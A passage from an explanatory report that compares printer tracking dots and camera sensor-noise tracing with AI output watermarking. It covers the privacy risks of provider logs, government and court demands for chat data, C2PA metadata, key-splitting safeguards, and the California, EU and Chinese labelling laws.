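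European police did not keep to that limit. By 2007, Europol, the EU's police agency, was handling more tracing requests about documents than about forged euros, according to *Tracking dots in printers*. Many of those documents may have been forged identity papers, which police have good reason to trace. But police were still using a system designed for banknotes mainly for other purposes, as the Dutch railway police had already done with tickets.

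### The case against them

Printer owners received no clear notice of the dots and could not turn them off. PC World warned that trying to disable the mechanism would probably break the printer. *Analysis of Printer Watermarking Techniques* (2014) notes that no law or regulation required companies to track customers this way or prevented them from offering an opt-out.

No US law limited what the government did with the information either. EFF pointed out that the Secret Service could trace a political pamphlet without a judge's approval, or share its knowledge of the code with foreign governments. The agency might even obtain a manufacturer's whole customer database instead of asking about individual pages. EFF did not show that the agency had done any of this, but complained that outsiders had no way to check.

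Ramasastry (2005), in *Printers and Privacy*, noted that the government seemed to have asked companies for customer information instead of using subpoenas. Internet providers had fought similar demands in court, but no judge had been asked to decide what the government could get from the printer companies.

Ramasastry also saw a threat to free speech, because the US Supreme Court protects anonymous political leaflets. In one example, a foreign student in the United States prints an anonymous protest against their home government. If American officials help that government trace the page, the student could be punished on returning home. EFF's lawyer Lee Tien compared such printing to samizdat, the dissident literature that people secretly copied and shared in the Soviet Union.

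An anonymous author has more to fear from an official who already has one page and wants to know who printed it than from mass surveillance of printing. Bray recognised this danger, and gave the example of a Cuban who prints religious tracts for a secret church on an office printer. Bray also doubted that police would bother to inspect billions of ordinary pages, and thought the source of a document was usually obvious anyway, a fair objection to the idea that dots allow mass surveillance.

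Anzuoni, who runs a small press in New York, found tracking dots in nearly all its publications, including a visual essay on political resistance in Hong Kong. The dots reveal little about a press that puts its name on its books, but they would matter much more to someone publishing anonymously.

None of these critics named a pamphleteer whom police had found through the dots, and in the Winner case the FBI's affidavit relied on other evidence. This does not show that the dots are harmless, because investigators can use them to find a suspect and then build the case on other evidence. People who know about the dots may also decide not to print a leaflet, which would leave no record.

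### The European Commission's answer

Satu Hassi, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, asked the European Commission whether printer manufacturers' practices complied with data protection and consumer law. According to OUT-LAW's *Commissioner says printers could break human rights law*, she also asked about what companies told their customers.

On 23 January 2008, Franco Frattini, the commissioner responsible for justice, replied that the Commission knew of no specific national or European law on tracking mechanisms in colour laser printers and copiers (*Answer given by Mr Frattini on behalf of the Commission*, 2008). He added that the tracking information did not necessarily relate to an identifiable person, and so was not necessarily personal data. Where it did allow someone to be identified, he said, processing it might violate the rights to privacy and to protection of personal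 data.

The answer was therefore a conditional warning, not a finding that printers broke the law. It noted that general privacy and data protection law applied whatever the technology. It did not address consumer law or whether manufacturers had to tell buyers about the dots.

The Commission was right that a serial number does not always identify a person. The Leipzig copy shop's number, for example, leads only to the shop. But European authorities were already connecting codes with people. *Tracking dots in printers* reports that the EU's member governments had agreed in 2003 to fund a Europol database, which Frattini's answer did not mention. The database would include "personal data of companies and persons related with the bitmap subject".

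EFF welcomed the answer but treated the dots as an American policy, and asked whether the United States was sharing the code with European governments. The papers released that December showed that European central banks had been involved from the beginning and received the decoding software.

The practical results seem to have been small. In The Register's *Secret printer ID codes may breach EU privacy laws*, an EFF representative said that a European ban was unlikely, but that the answer might give officials some leverage. No European law specifically on tracking dots is known to have followed. More than a decade later, dys2p still found dots on most of the colour prints it collected.

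A later court ruling makes it harder to argue that a serial number is not personal data. In 2016, the EU's Court of Justice held in *Breyer* that a temporary Internet address can be personal data for a website operator that has legal means of finding out who used it. By the same reasoning, a printer's serial number would probably be personal data for police who can obtain the sales records, although the court did not rule on printers.

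### Sensor noise in court

Fridrich and colleagues delivered working code to the US Air Force and the FBI as part of an Air Force project, so the government had the software early. They also published their camera research in scientific journals, so experts for the defence could read how the method worked and test it on other cameras. Iuliani and colleagues later ran such tests without needing a manufacturer's permission.

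In *United States v. Railey* (2011), a federal court in Alabama allowed PRNU evidence after a challenge under the Daubert test. US federal judges use this test, named after a 1993 Supreme Court case, to decide whether expert evidence is reliable enough for a jury to hear. They can consider:

- whether anyone has tested the method
- whether other scientists have reviewed it
- its known or potential error rate
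- whether standards control its use
- whether specialists generally accept it

A method does not have to satisfy every item on the list. In 2011, PRNU did well on most of them. Researchers had published it, and the large Flickr test had measured its error rate.

The ruling came from one trial court, so it does not bind other judges, and it did not establish that PRNU is reliable for every camera. After the court admitted the evidence, the defence could still question the examiner, present its own expert and argue that the match was wrong.

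There is no well-known ruling on how the false matches found since 2020 affect PRNU's admissibility. A court that only cited *Railey* would miss the problem, because phones now process photographs very differently. A party could raise it under the federal rule on expert evidence. As amended in 2023, the rule explicitly requires the side presenting an expert to show that the opinion more likely than not reflects a reliable application of the method to the facts. An error rate measured on cameras from before 2009 should not be enough to show this for a photograph from a recent iPhone.

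ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, requires a laboratory to validate methods it has developed itself and standard methods it uses outside their intended scope. In 2010, Geradts and Van Houten were already describing the validation of PRNU in large databases as a concern for forensic scientists. But a phone update is easy to overlook under such a standard, because it changes the photographs but not the laboratory's procedure.

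### Linking accounts through photographs

PRNU also raises a privacy problem, because sensor noise can link an anonymous account to holiday pictures that someone posted under their own name from the same phone. Deleting the metadata does not prevent this. Nobody needs to seize the phone, because the public photographs can supply its noise pattern.

Bertini, Sharma and colleagues tested this idea in *Smartphone Verification and User Profiles Linking Across Social Networks by Camera Fingerprinting* (2015), using five smartphones and three social networks, which degraded the pictures during uploading. Their method matched profiles across the networks with an average accuracy of more than 99%, and pictures to phones with an accuracy of about 96%.

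Five phones are far too few to show what would happen on a real network. If a platform compared an anonymous account with a million others at the Flickr test's false positive rate of 2.4 in 100,000, it would get about 24 false matches. If it compared all million accounts with one another, it would make about 500 billion comparisons and get about 12 million false links. Phones that share software patterns would add many more.

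A targeted search is much more dangerous to the account's owner. If an employer suspects six people of running an anonymous account, and one of them does, the chance of falsely matching any of the other five is only about 1 in 8,000 at that rate. The employer would need technical help and enough photographs from each person, but not a court order or the platform's cooperation. The account's owner might never learn how the employer found them.

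The same method could help police connect child abuse images from different cases, or find the owner of an account that posts them. Whether its use is objectionable depends on the purpose and the choice of accounts. The admissibility test in *Railey* controls neither, because it applies only when somebody brings the result to court.

PRNU probably drew less protest than the dots partly because few people knew about it. Printer owners did not protest about the dots until they learned of them in 2004, so their earlier silence did not mean they approved. Publishing a paper in an engineering journal does not inform ordinary phone owners that two accounts can be linked.

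But awareness cannot explain the whole difference. Printer companies chose to add an identifying code and could have left it out or told buyers about it. No camera company added PRNU for governments, and identifying a camera does not require a manufacturer's customer list. Those facts would still matter if everyone knew about both methods. For linking accounts, however, the objection is sound, and the lack of protest is almost no evidence that people would accept it.

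### Six tests for a tracing system

The two histories suggest six tests for a method of tracing people's outputs. The table shows how the dots and PRNU do on each.

| Test | Tracking dots | PRNU |
|---|---|---|
| Public notice | Little before 2004 | Published research, but few users told |
| Legal basis | No specific law known to the Commission in 2008 | General rules on searches and evidence |
| Limited purpose | Promised for currency, but used more widely | Depends on the investigation |
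| Controlled access | Restricted software, but an unencrypted Xerox code | Anyone with enough photographs |
| Published error rates | None known from manufacturers | Yes, but older rates do not fit many newer phones |
| Chance to contest | Difficult while the code was secret | Available in court, but not against private account linking |

Three of the tests are well established in existing law. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires a legal basis when public authorities interfere with private life. European data protection law requires a specified purpose for personal data. The right to a fair trial includes the chance to contest evidence, although that right does not apply when an employer quietly links two accounts.

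The other three are mainly inferences from the record, with some support in law. European data protection law generally requires organisations to tell people how their personal data is used and to keep it secure, but this covers a printer's code only if the code counts as personal data. In the United States, the case for public notice rests mostly on what happened without it. The Daubert test lets a judge consider error rates but does not require anyone to publish them. The reason to require publication is that outside researchers found PRNU's false matches on newer phones by comparing their results with published rates.

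The JBMA planned to control access by registering every copy of its decoding software, but EFF could read the DocuColor code without the software because Xerox had not encrypted it. Encryption would have kept out private snoopers, but it would also have prevented EFF from discovering that the printers recorded the date and time. A system that relies on a secret key therefore needs another way for outsiders to find out what it records.

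Defendants can also lose the chance to contest a trace even when a court is involved. If investigators use a printer code or a camera noise match only to choose a suspect, and then rely on a confession or a search, the defendant may never learn that tracing was used. To give defendants that chance, investigators would have to disclose every tracing result that led to them, including any they do not plan to use as evidence.

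## What does tracing AI outputs reveal about users, and can that be limited?

Tracking dots can reveal which printer produced a page and when. An AI provider's log can also contain everything the user asked, including drafts they never published. How much privacy a user loses through tracing therefore depends on whether identifying details are in the output or only in the provider's records, and on who can get them.

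### What each method exposes

The table runs from the least revealing method to the most.

| Method | What it can reveal | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Mark naming only the provider | Somebody used this company's AI | Anyone with the detector |
| Mark naming the account | Which outputs came from the same account | Anyone who can decode the payload |
| Metadata with time, place or identity | When and where someone made the file, and perhaps their name | Anyone with the file |
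| Provider log | Whole conversations, uploaded files and payment details | The provider, and anyone who can compel or hack it |

Even a provider's mark shows that somebody used AI. Huang, Raffel and colleagues (2026) warn in *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* that anyone with an unrestricted detector could scan a person's public posts to learn which topics they use AI for. A scammer could use this information to write a more convincing message, and a rival could use it to embarrass a columnist.

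An account mark also links outputs to each other. Suppose a dissident uses one account to polish an anonymous pamphlet and a signed newsletter. Anyone who can decode the mark will find the same number in both, and can identify the pamphlet's author without the provider's customer list.

Metadata that includes a name or an exact location is worse for privacy, because anyone can read it without a secret key. If it gives only the model and the time, as in OpenAI's sample response, it reveals less than an account number would.

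The log contains far more information, though fewer people can read it. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025) lists conversations, files, credentials, searches and payment information among the things people entrust to the company. OpenAI was resisting a demand to hand over chats, so it had reason to stress how sensitive this data is, but the list is hard to dispute.

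### How many people share a mark?

According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, more than a billion people use the company's models each week. Take a round billion accounts, and suppose a provider spreads them evenly over the possible values of an *n*-bit payload. The average anonymity set is then:

1,000,000,000 ÷ 2ⁿ

The last column of the table assumes the investigator already knows that the author lives in a town where 6,000 people have accounts.

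| Payload | Possible values | Accounts with the author's value, worldwide | Accounts with the author's value, in the town |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 billion | 6,000 |
| 10 bits | 1,024 | About 977,000 | About 7 |
| 20 bits | About 1 million | About 950 | Almost always 1 |
| 30 bits | About 1.07 billion | 1 | 1 |

A 10-bit mark could expose a whistleblower in a small office, even though a provider might call it anonymous because nearly a million people share each value. If 30 people in the office have accounts, the chance that any of the other 29 shares the whistleblower's value is only about 3%. An employer able to decode the mark could compare the leaked document with marked work from each employee.

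The provider could prevent this by putting a new random number in every output and keeping a private table that links the numbers to accounts. The employer would then learn nothing by comparing documents, but a court could order the provider to search the table.

A timestamp narrows the search in much the same way for anyone who has the log. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so a time exact to the second gives nearly 25 bits of information.

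### When police ask for a chat history

*DHS Ordered OpenAI To Share User Data In First Known Warrant* (Brewster, October 2025) describes a search warrant unsealed in Maine. US federal agents had struggled to identify the person running a child abuse site on the dark web. While chatting with an undercover agent, the site's administrator mentioned using ChatGPT and described particular prompts and responses.

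The government asked OpenAI who had entered those prompts. It also asked for names, addresses, payment data and the person's other ChatGPT conversations, according to Pfefferkorn's *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (2025). OpenAI supplied a spreadsheet of data. The prompts seemed unrelated to the alleged crimes, according to Gizmodo.

In this case, a few harmless prompts were enough to justify a request for the rest of the account's conversations. This is the main difference from tracking dots, which can lead police to a printer but don't give them a copy of everything else its owner has printed.

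Pfefferkorn considers this warrant properly limited because it covered one account and the government had evidence linking that user to the sites. The greater worry is what Pfefferkorn calls a "reverse prompt warrant", which would be used to identify everyone who entered a certain query. Police have made similar demands for Google searches. A request for everyone who looked up the address of a burned house might identify the arsonist, but also party guests and a pizza delivery driver.

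Tracing an output to an account is always a reverse search, since it starts with the output and looks for the person. If OpenAI searched its log for the exact picture of the councillor, it would probably find one account, but a search for prompts about the councillor and bribery might find reporters, political opponents and the councillor's own lawyer.

Such requests can multiply quickly. Geofence warrants, used to identify every phone that was in a particular area, grew to more than a quarter of all US warrants Google received, according to *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (Pfefferkorn, 2026). Google eventually changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer comply.

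In June 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Chatrie* that constitutional privacy protections cover this location data. Justice Kagan wrote that people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do", The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. That reasoning could easily apply to chatbots. But the court did not decide whether the geofence warrant in the case was valid, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss, so the ruling does not settle whether a reverse prompt warrant would be.

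Putting an account number in a watermark could also weaken users' legal protection. OpenAI discloses prompts and responses to US police only under a warrant or its equivalent, but it accepts a subpoena for other account data, such as a name or email address (OpenAI, 2025). US prosecutors can often issue a subpoena without a judge's approval. If the watermark gave them the account number, they might not need a warrant to learn who made the output.

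### How often governments ask

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page and earlier reports show that government requests have grown rapidly. In these requests, "content" means prompts, outputs and files, and "non-content" means details such as names and payment information.

| Period | Non-content requests | Content requests | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
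| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

The total rose about elevenfold, from 71 to 794. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed content in response to 62 of the 75 requests, covering 84 accounts. It granted only one of the ten emergency requests. The table excludes US national security demands, which the company can report only as a range (0 to 249 for that half-year).

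Anthropic received no requests in the first half of 2025. In the second half, it received two requests for content and 20 for other data, and it provided data for both content requests and seven of the others.

These numbers are small for services with so many users, but they do not measure how many people a search affects. A reverse search of a billion accounts that found one match would be reported as one request and one account.

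### When a court orders a company to keep everything

Users' chats can also end up in a lawsuit that has nothing to do with them. The New York Times is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and in May 2025 the court ordered the company to keep chats even after users deleted them. According to an OpenAI filing quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025), the judge worried that people who used ChatGPT to get around the newspaper's paywall might be especially likely to delete the evidence.

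OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) says that the company normally removes deleted chats within 30 days. The court order suspended these deletions for ordinary ChatGPT users and for most companies using the API. It did not affect business customers with a "zero data retention" agreement, because OpenAI had never stored their prompts or outputs. OpenAI's obligation to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025, but when the company updated the page that October, it still held some data from April to September.

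The newspapers also wanted to read users' chats. According to OpenAI, the Times first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that the dispute then narrowed to 20 million, which OpenAI had sampled at random from chats dated December 2022 to November 2024.

OpenAI offered to search the sample and hand over only conversations involving the plaintiffs. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected this, and a district judge upheld the decision in January 2026, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026)).

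OpenAI had to remove identifying details from the 20 million chats, and a protective order limited their use. Wang found that OpenAI had not shown how users would be at risk despite these protections, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). The protections make casual snooping much harder, but a chat with the name removed may still identify the user if it describes their job, illness and village.

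### Signed metadata and the people behind it

C2PA raises different concerns because photographers and news organisations use it as well as AI companies. According to the World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, a review based on research up to mid-2025, C2PA tools can record precise locations and details about a file's creator. An expert who tested the standard while observing an election warned that metadata could expose people to persecution by identifying a smartphone and its owner.

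The standard's own assessment of possible harms describes governments that issue digital certificates to all citizens and require journalists to identify themselves online. The certificates could then help those governments find and punish journalists.

In response, the drafters removed named people from the core standard in version 2.0. But a month later, a separate group formed to develop optional identity statements, which can draw on government documents, professional credentials or social media accounts. A tool can therefore follow the core standard without naming anybody, but a government or an employer could still demand the identity statements.

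The guidance also requires tools to get a creator's consent before they collect provenance data, but World Privacy Forum points out that the drafters cannot enforce this. Creators may also feel pressure to consent, because if viewers come to distrust files without C2PA metadata, a photographer who leaves it out to protect a source may look dishonest.

Creators can redact some details, such as a location, but the file then records that somebody removed information of that type, and the edit history must stay. Redaction may also miss copies of the metadata that a company has stored elsewhere. For anyone who needs to hide a location, it is therefore safer to prevent the tool from recording it than to redact it later.

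For AI images, these criticisms are mostly about what could happen. The manifest, as OpenAI documents it, lists the issuer, model and time, but not the user's name. If a provider leaves identity and location out of the manifest, C2PA exposes little more than a watermark that identifies only the provider.

### What a public detector learns

People who check a file also reveal something about themselves. Rijo reports that Google's SynthID Detector site deletes an upload after returning the result, but keeps a "media signature", a kind of fingerprint of the file, for 24 hours. Users have to sign in, as they do to check a file in Gemini.

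A journalist who checks a leaked picture sends it to Google from an identifiable account. If Google linked the signatures to accounts, it could, for a day, tell who had checked the same file. Deleting the upload limits the damage from a later breach, but the journalist still has to trust what Google says it keeps.

Google has good reasons to control access to its detector. Huang and colleagues describe how someone could edit an AI output repeatedly, testing it each time, until the watermark disappeared. Sign-in, daily limits and Google's ban on bulk checks make that harder. A detector that ran on the journalist's computer would protect the journalist's privacy but would also give an attacker unlimited attempts.

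C2PA avoids this conflict because anyone can check a signature with a public key, without uploading the file. A journalist with a sensitive picture can check for a signature first and use an online detector only if the metadata is missing.

### Keeping less information

One safeguard is to put only the provider's name in the mark and require a warrant to look up the account. This prevents employers and strangers from linking a person's outputs. But the provider still has to keep a log, so users have to trust it to protect that log and refuse improper requests, and trust judges to reject overly broad warrants. The protection also varies by company. Pfefferkorn notes that xAI's policy mentions subpoenas and court orders as well as warrants, but does not clearly require a warrant for content.

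Deleting logs sooner limits what a thief or a court can obtain. A provider that keeps records for 30 days instead of a year holds about a twelfth as many. But OpenAI's 30-day retention period for ChatGPT starts only when a user deletes a chat. A careful criminal who deletes everything may therefore leave fewer records than an ordinary user who keeps years of conversations. Deleting everyone's chats after a fixed period would be fairer, though many people want to keep their old ones.

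The 2025 preservation order showed that a court can suspend a deletion policy, but the order could not recover data that OpenAI had never stored. Proton VPN, a service that hides its users' network addresses, also protects users by not storing data. According to CyberInsider, it received 47 legally binding requests in the first half of 2026 and could not identify a user in response to any of them because it keeps no connection logs. This protects blackmailers from such requests as completely as it protects dissidents.

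As a compromise, a provider could delete most logs quickly and keep only the relevant ones for longer. US law lets an agency ask a provider to preserve an account's data for 90 days while the agency seeks a warrant or other legal order. Anthropic received seven such requests in the second half of 2025, covering 29 accounts. This approach works only if the victim discovers the harm before the provider deletes the records.

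A provider could also keep hashes of its outputs instead of the outputs themselves. A hash, an account number and a time need only about 40 bytes, so records for 100 million images a day would take about 1.5 terabytes a year, which fits on one hard drive. An employee browsing the database could not see the images, but an investigator with an original file could find the account used to make it.

Hashing is much less effective at hiding prompts than long outputs. Suppose a prompt consists of a standard question plus the name of one of 20,000 medicines. A computer can hash all 20,000 versions in well under a second and identify the medicine the user asked about. A long output is much harder to guess because it could have been worded in so many ways. A provider that wants to trace published outputs should therefore store hashes of long outputs and delete the prompts, which it doesn't need for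 an exact match.

Even then, an official who has a banned leaflet can hash it and find the account that produced it. Hashes limit what people can learn by browsing the records, but a censor can run the same search that a victim can. Hashes also miss altered copies, unless the provider uses looser summaries and accepts more false matches.

### Dividing control

To prevent one organisation from identifying users by itself, a provider can encrypt the account numbers and split the key, a technique called secret sharing. If the key is 101 (real keys are far longer), software might give the provider the random string 011 and an independent body the string 110. Comparing the strings bit by bit, and writing 1 wherever they differ and 0 wherever they match, recovers 101. Neither string by itself reveals anything about the key.

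Requiring both pieces is risky if one organisation might lose its piece. Other schemes divide a key among three organisations so that any two can recover it. If each has an independent 5% chance of leaking or misusing its piece, the chance that at least two do so is about 0.7%. If each also has an independent 5% chance of losing its piece, the chance of losing access to the key falls to about 0.7% as well.

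The chances may not be independent. A government could order any organisation in its territory to hand over its piece of the key, so all three should be in different countries. They should also decrypt one record at a time, because anyone who obtained the whole key could read every account number. The provider knows which account made each request, so users have to trust it not to keep an unencrypted copy of the records. An outside auditor could check for one but might miss it.

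In August 2026, Huang and colleagues proposed another way to divide control, in which a provider can give someone a detection key that works only on certain topics. The software first generates a trial response and uses a classifier to assign it a topic, such as medicine. It then combines a master key with the topic to produce a topic-specific secret, which it uses to watermark the final response.

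Someone with a medical detection key can calculate the secret for medical texts but not for others. To that person, a watermarked text about sport should look the same as an unmarked one. A company's compliance team could therefore check published reports for AI use without being able to test confidential legal drafts. This limit would be built into the key, whereas the JBMA could only ask police and central banks to promise not to misuse its printer software.

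The prototype is not yet reliable enough for that. With five topics, keys detected 86% to 98% of the watermarked texts they were meant to detect, but also 14% to 33% of texts on other topics. Huang and colleagues attribute the unwanted matches to the false positive rate of the code behind the watermark. The medical key detected 86% of medical texts and 22% to 33% of the others. If it matches unmarked text as often as it matches those other texts, a match multiplies the odds that a text is watermarked by less than four.

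The prototype also leaves the first 100 tokens unmarked, so it cannot help with a short threat. The scheme does not limit what the provider can detect, because the provider has the master key. An authorised person can still misuse a key within its topic. For example, a government that wanted to find AI-assisted dissent could demand the key for politics.

### Victims and anonymous authors

Providers already pass on far more information about images of child abuse than governments request. OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the first half of 2026, about 160 for every government request it received. Anthropic reported 5,005 pieces of content in the second half of 2025. These figures can include material that users uploaded, so they do not measure how many abuse images AI produced. When a provider detects the material on its own service,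 it already knows which account was involved, so nobody has to trace a published picture.

Tracing matters more to someone who discovers a fake nude picture of themselves months after it was made. A watermark that identifies only the provider would tell them which company to approach, but by then the company might have deleted the record of who made the picture. If the record still exists, the victim may not need to wait for the police, because OpenAI also accepts subpoenas in civil cases (OpenAI, 2026).

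An employer could use the same route against a whistleblower who had asked a chatbot to disguise their writing style. OpenAI says it will notify users before disclosing data in civil cases, where legally possible and appropriate. Notice gives the whistleblower a chance to object, but could also give the maker of the fake nude time to destroy evidence. A judge could resolve this by ordering the provider to preserve the record before it notifies the user.

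Images and text could reasonably have different rules. A provider could keep hashes of realistic images, video and voices for a year, with encrypted account numbers and a split key, but delete the link between text and accounts much sooner. Victims of fake nudes would have more time to act, while whistleblowers and dissidents, who are more likely to need help with writing than with images, would leave fewer traceable records. However, some people who write threats or run scams would avoid being traced, and a dissident who makes a realistic picture mocking a president could still be traced for the full year.

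Requiring a court order does not help that dissident if the courts enforce censorship. The provider might refuse a foreign government's demand, but the dissident cannot count on that, especially if the company has staff in the country. Running a model privately is safer for those with the equipment and skill, but people who make abusive pictures can do it too. As more of these abusers switch to private models, the provider's logs can help fewer victims, while everyone who still uses the hosted service loses just as much privacy.

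## What do current laws require of AI tracing?

In 2008, the European Commission knew of no specific law on printer tracking dots. California, the European Union, China and India now have laws on hidden marks in AI outputs. These laws differ mainly in what the mark must identify and whether the company must keep a record that connects the mark to a user.

### California

California's AI Transparency Act began to apply on 2 August 2026. At first it covered image, video and audio generators with more than a million monthly users, but not text, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). An amending law, SB 1000, took effect on 30 September and removed the user threshold. The act now covers any image, video or audio generator that the public can use in California, except some video games and, until 2029, assistive technology.

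Under the text of SB 1000 published by CalMatters (2026), a news organisation, providers must put a hidden disclosure in their images, video and audio, as far as technically feasible. It has to convey:

- the provider's name
- the name and version of the AI system
- the time and date
- a unique identifier
- whether the system created or altered the content

The provider can put these details in the file itself or on a permanent web page that the mark links to, so a short code in a watermark could be enough.

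Providers don't have to mark what the act calls minor modifications, such as cropping, resizing, sharpening or changing the colours, so a real photograph is less likely to carry an AI mark because of a trivial edit. An AI tool that redraws the lettering on a sign probably goes beyond sharpening, so the provider would still have to mark the result.

The unique identifier matters most for tracing. It can be a random number for each output instead of an account number, and the act neither requires nor forbids a private table linking these numbers to accounts. In the councillor's case, the investigator would learn from the disclosure which company to contact and which number to ask about, but the company might have kept no record linking that number to an account.

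Each provider must also offer a free public checker or direct users to someone else's. The checker must accept uploads and web addresses, and it must not show personal information unless the person concerned has expressly agreed to have it included in the file. The provider may limit access to prevent misuse, but must not demand more personal information from users than is strictly necessary. It is debatable whether a compulsory sign-in, like the one on Google's SynthID Detector, meets that standard.

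Until September, the act protected "personal provenance data". This covered personal information and any unique device, system or service information "reasonably capable of being associated with a particular user", but not information inside a digital signature, according to *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025) in AGORA, a database of AI laws. With some exceptions, providers could not retain such data from files that people submitted to their checkers, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026).

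SB 1000 dropped the term, along with its exception for digital signatures, and refers instead to "personal information", as California's consumer privacy law defines it. That definition is also broad and includes unique identifiers linked to a person, so an account number in a watermark would probably count under either version. Both versions mainly restrict the public checker, so a provider can still put an account number in the watermark if the checker doesn't reveal it.

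From 1 January 2027, social media sites and other platforms with more than two million monthly users must look for provenance data that follows recognised standards and show users the information it contains about a file's origin. To the extent technically feasible, they must also avoid knowingly stripping that data. Another law signed in September, AB 2713, clarifies that they don't have to keep or display personal information (CalMatters, 2026). If platforms comply, investigators will much more often receive files with their metadata intact.

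From the same date, sites that offer AI systems for download may not knowingly offer one that leaves out the hidden disclosure. This is the only part of the act aimed at models that people run privately, but someone who downloads a compliant system can still switch the disclosure off.

AB 853 requires cameras and phones made for sale from 2028 to offer a hidden disclosure and include it by default. The disclosure will contain the manufacturer's name, the device's name and version number, and the time. The law doesn't require a serial number, so the disclosure will identify a type of device, whereas the dots from a DocuColor printer identify one machine.

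The state's attorney general and local government lawyers can seek $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. Morgan Lewis notes that private individuals cannot sue under the act, so the councillor could not use it against a company that failed to mark the picture.

### The European Union

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text so that software can detect them as artificial. Since 2 August 2026 this has applied to systems new to the market, and since 2 December to older ones too, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

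The article doesn't require the mark to name the provider, the model or the user. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drafted, gives more detail.

| Measure | Status in the code |
|---|---|
| Signed metadata stating that AI was involved | Required where the file format allows it |
| Hidden watermark | Required, except in very short text |
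| Names of the provider and the AI system | Encouraged |
| Model identifier and version | Optional |
| Fingerprinting or logging of outputs | Optional |
| Logging of prompts | No general duty |

The watermark requirement applies to plain text longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words. The code doesn't name a metadata standard, but IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, considers C2PA the only technology that fits the description.

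In a statement included in *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), from Sen. Becker's office, the chairs of the group that wrote these European rules called them "aligned" with California's. That description is fair for hidden marks and free checkers, but a European mark can meet the code's minimum by showing only that AI was involved. The certificate behind signed metadata will still usually name the company.

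Signing the code is voluntary. According to the European Commission, signatories can rely on it to show that they comply with the law, while other companies must prove that their own methods are adequate. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July (European Commission, 2026). The Commission lists 95 signatories to the section for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. ElevenLabs, Midjourney and xAI are not on the list, but Article 50 applies to any company that offers a generator in the EU.

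The first draft required fingerprinting or logging "where necessary", according to Freshfields, but the drafters later relaxed this requirement. A signatory that does log for this purpose may record only outputs. It must let users control what it records and for how long, and delete the logs once they have served their purpose. These conditions protect ordinary users well, but a blackmailer could presumably choose the shortest retention period available.

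The rules for checkers are stricter than some current practice. Signatories must delete uploaded content immediately after the check and may keep only minimal data, such as traffic logs, for security. Google keeps a "media signature" for 24 hours, which would have to fit that exception. Signatories may restrict text detectors to verified experts such as police, journalists and researchers. By 2 February 2027, they must also make their detectors work together, for example by putting a public marker in the file that shows which detector to use. Investigators would then not have to try each company's checker in turn.

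### When a mark becomes personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to an identifiable person. It does not cover a mark that names only the provider, but an account number is personal data for the company that holds the customer list. A random output number is also personal data for that company if it keeps a table linking the number to an account.

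In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that coded data can be personal for the organisation that holds the key but not for a recipient who has no realistic way of identifying anyone. By that reasoning, an account number might not be personal data for a stranger who decodes it, but it probably would be for an employer who can compare a leaked document with marked work from each employee.

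A provider that links marks to accounts needs a legal ground and a purpose for the link, and must delete it when it is no longer needed for that purpose. Article 50 of the AI Act doesn't require any link to a user, so the provider cannot claim that the Act obliges it to keep one. It would probably have to rely on a legitimate interest, such as preventing abuse, and weigh that interest against its users' rights.

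WITNESS, a human rights group that works with video evidence, argued in its *Input to the Second Draft of the First Code of Practice* (2026) that the GDPR was not enough to protect privacy. It pointed out that people disagree about which parts of signed metadata are personal data, and it expected other countries to copy the code, including some with no equivalent of the GDPR. Under the final code, signatories are to leave privacy-sensitive information out of the richer metadata unless it is strictly necessary or the user asks for it, which is close to what WITNESS had requested.

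### China

The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) took effect on 1 September 2025. Article 5 requires providers to put their name or code, along with a content number, in each file's metadata. The accompanying national standard also covers companies that offer AI through APIs, according to Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*.

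The measures also require visible labels, and they regulate later stages of distribution than the Californian or European rules on hidden marks do. Platforms must check uploads for hidden labels and add a visible one if they find them (Technology's Legal Edge, *China released new measures for labelling AI-generated and synthetic content*, 2025). People who publish synthetic content must declare it, according to Loeb & Loeb's *China's AI Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025). Nobody may maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide a label, or supply tools for doing so (Rahmat Lim & Partners, *China further regulates AI-generated content*). Companies including DeepSeek, Zhipu, Douyin and Xiaohongshu had adopted watermarks, disclaimers or detection tools by the time enforcement began, according to Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules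 to Curb Misuse* (2025).

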